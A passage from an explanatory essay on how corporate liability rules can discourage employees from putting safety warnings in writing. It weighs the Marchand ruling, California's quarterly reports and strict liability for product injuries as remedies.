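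Liability can also discourage people from writing warnings down. In the example of the faulty product, an engineer's email about a possible fault could raise the penalty from zero to €60 million. The company's lawyers would then have good reason to ask her to telephone next time. Her manager might still hear the warning, but he could forget it more easily, and nobody above him would find it in the files.

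*Marchand* reduces this incentive a little, because the court counted the empty minutes against the directors. California's quarterly reports also reduce it, but only for the risks they cover. Fining a company for the injuries its product causes, whether or not it knew about the fault, would be more thorough. Releasing the untested product would then cost €12 million on average with or without the email, and the company would want its engineers to speak up while repairs were still possible.

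Such a rule would also punish a careful company whose test missed the fault. It would have little effect on a company that couldn't afford to pay for the damage. And because the company would pay the fine, an executive who expected to sell her shares and leave within a year might still prefer not to receive the email.
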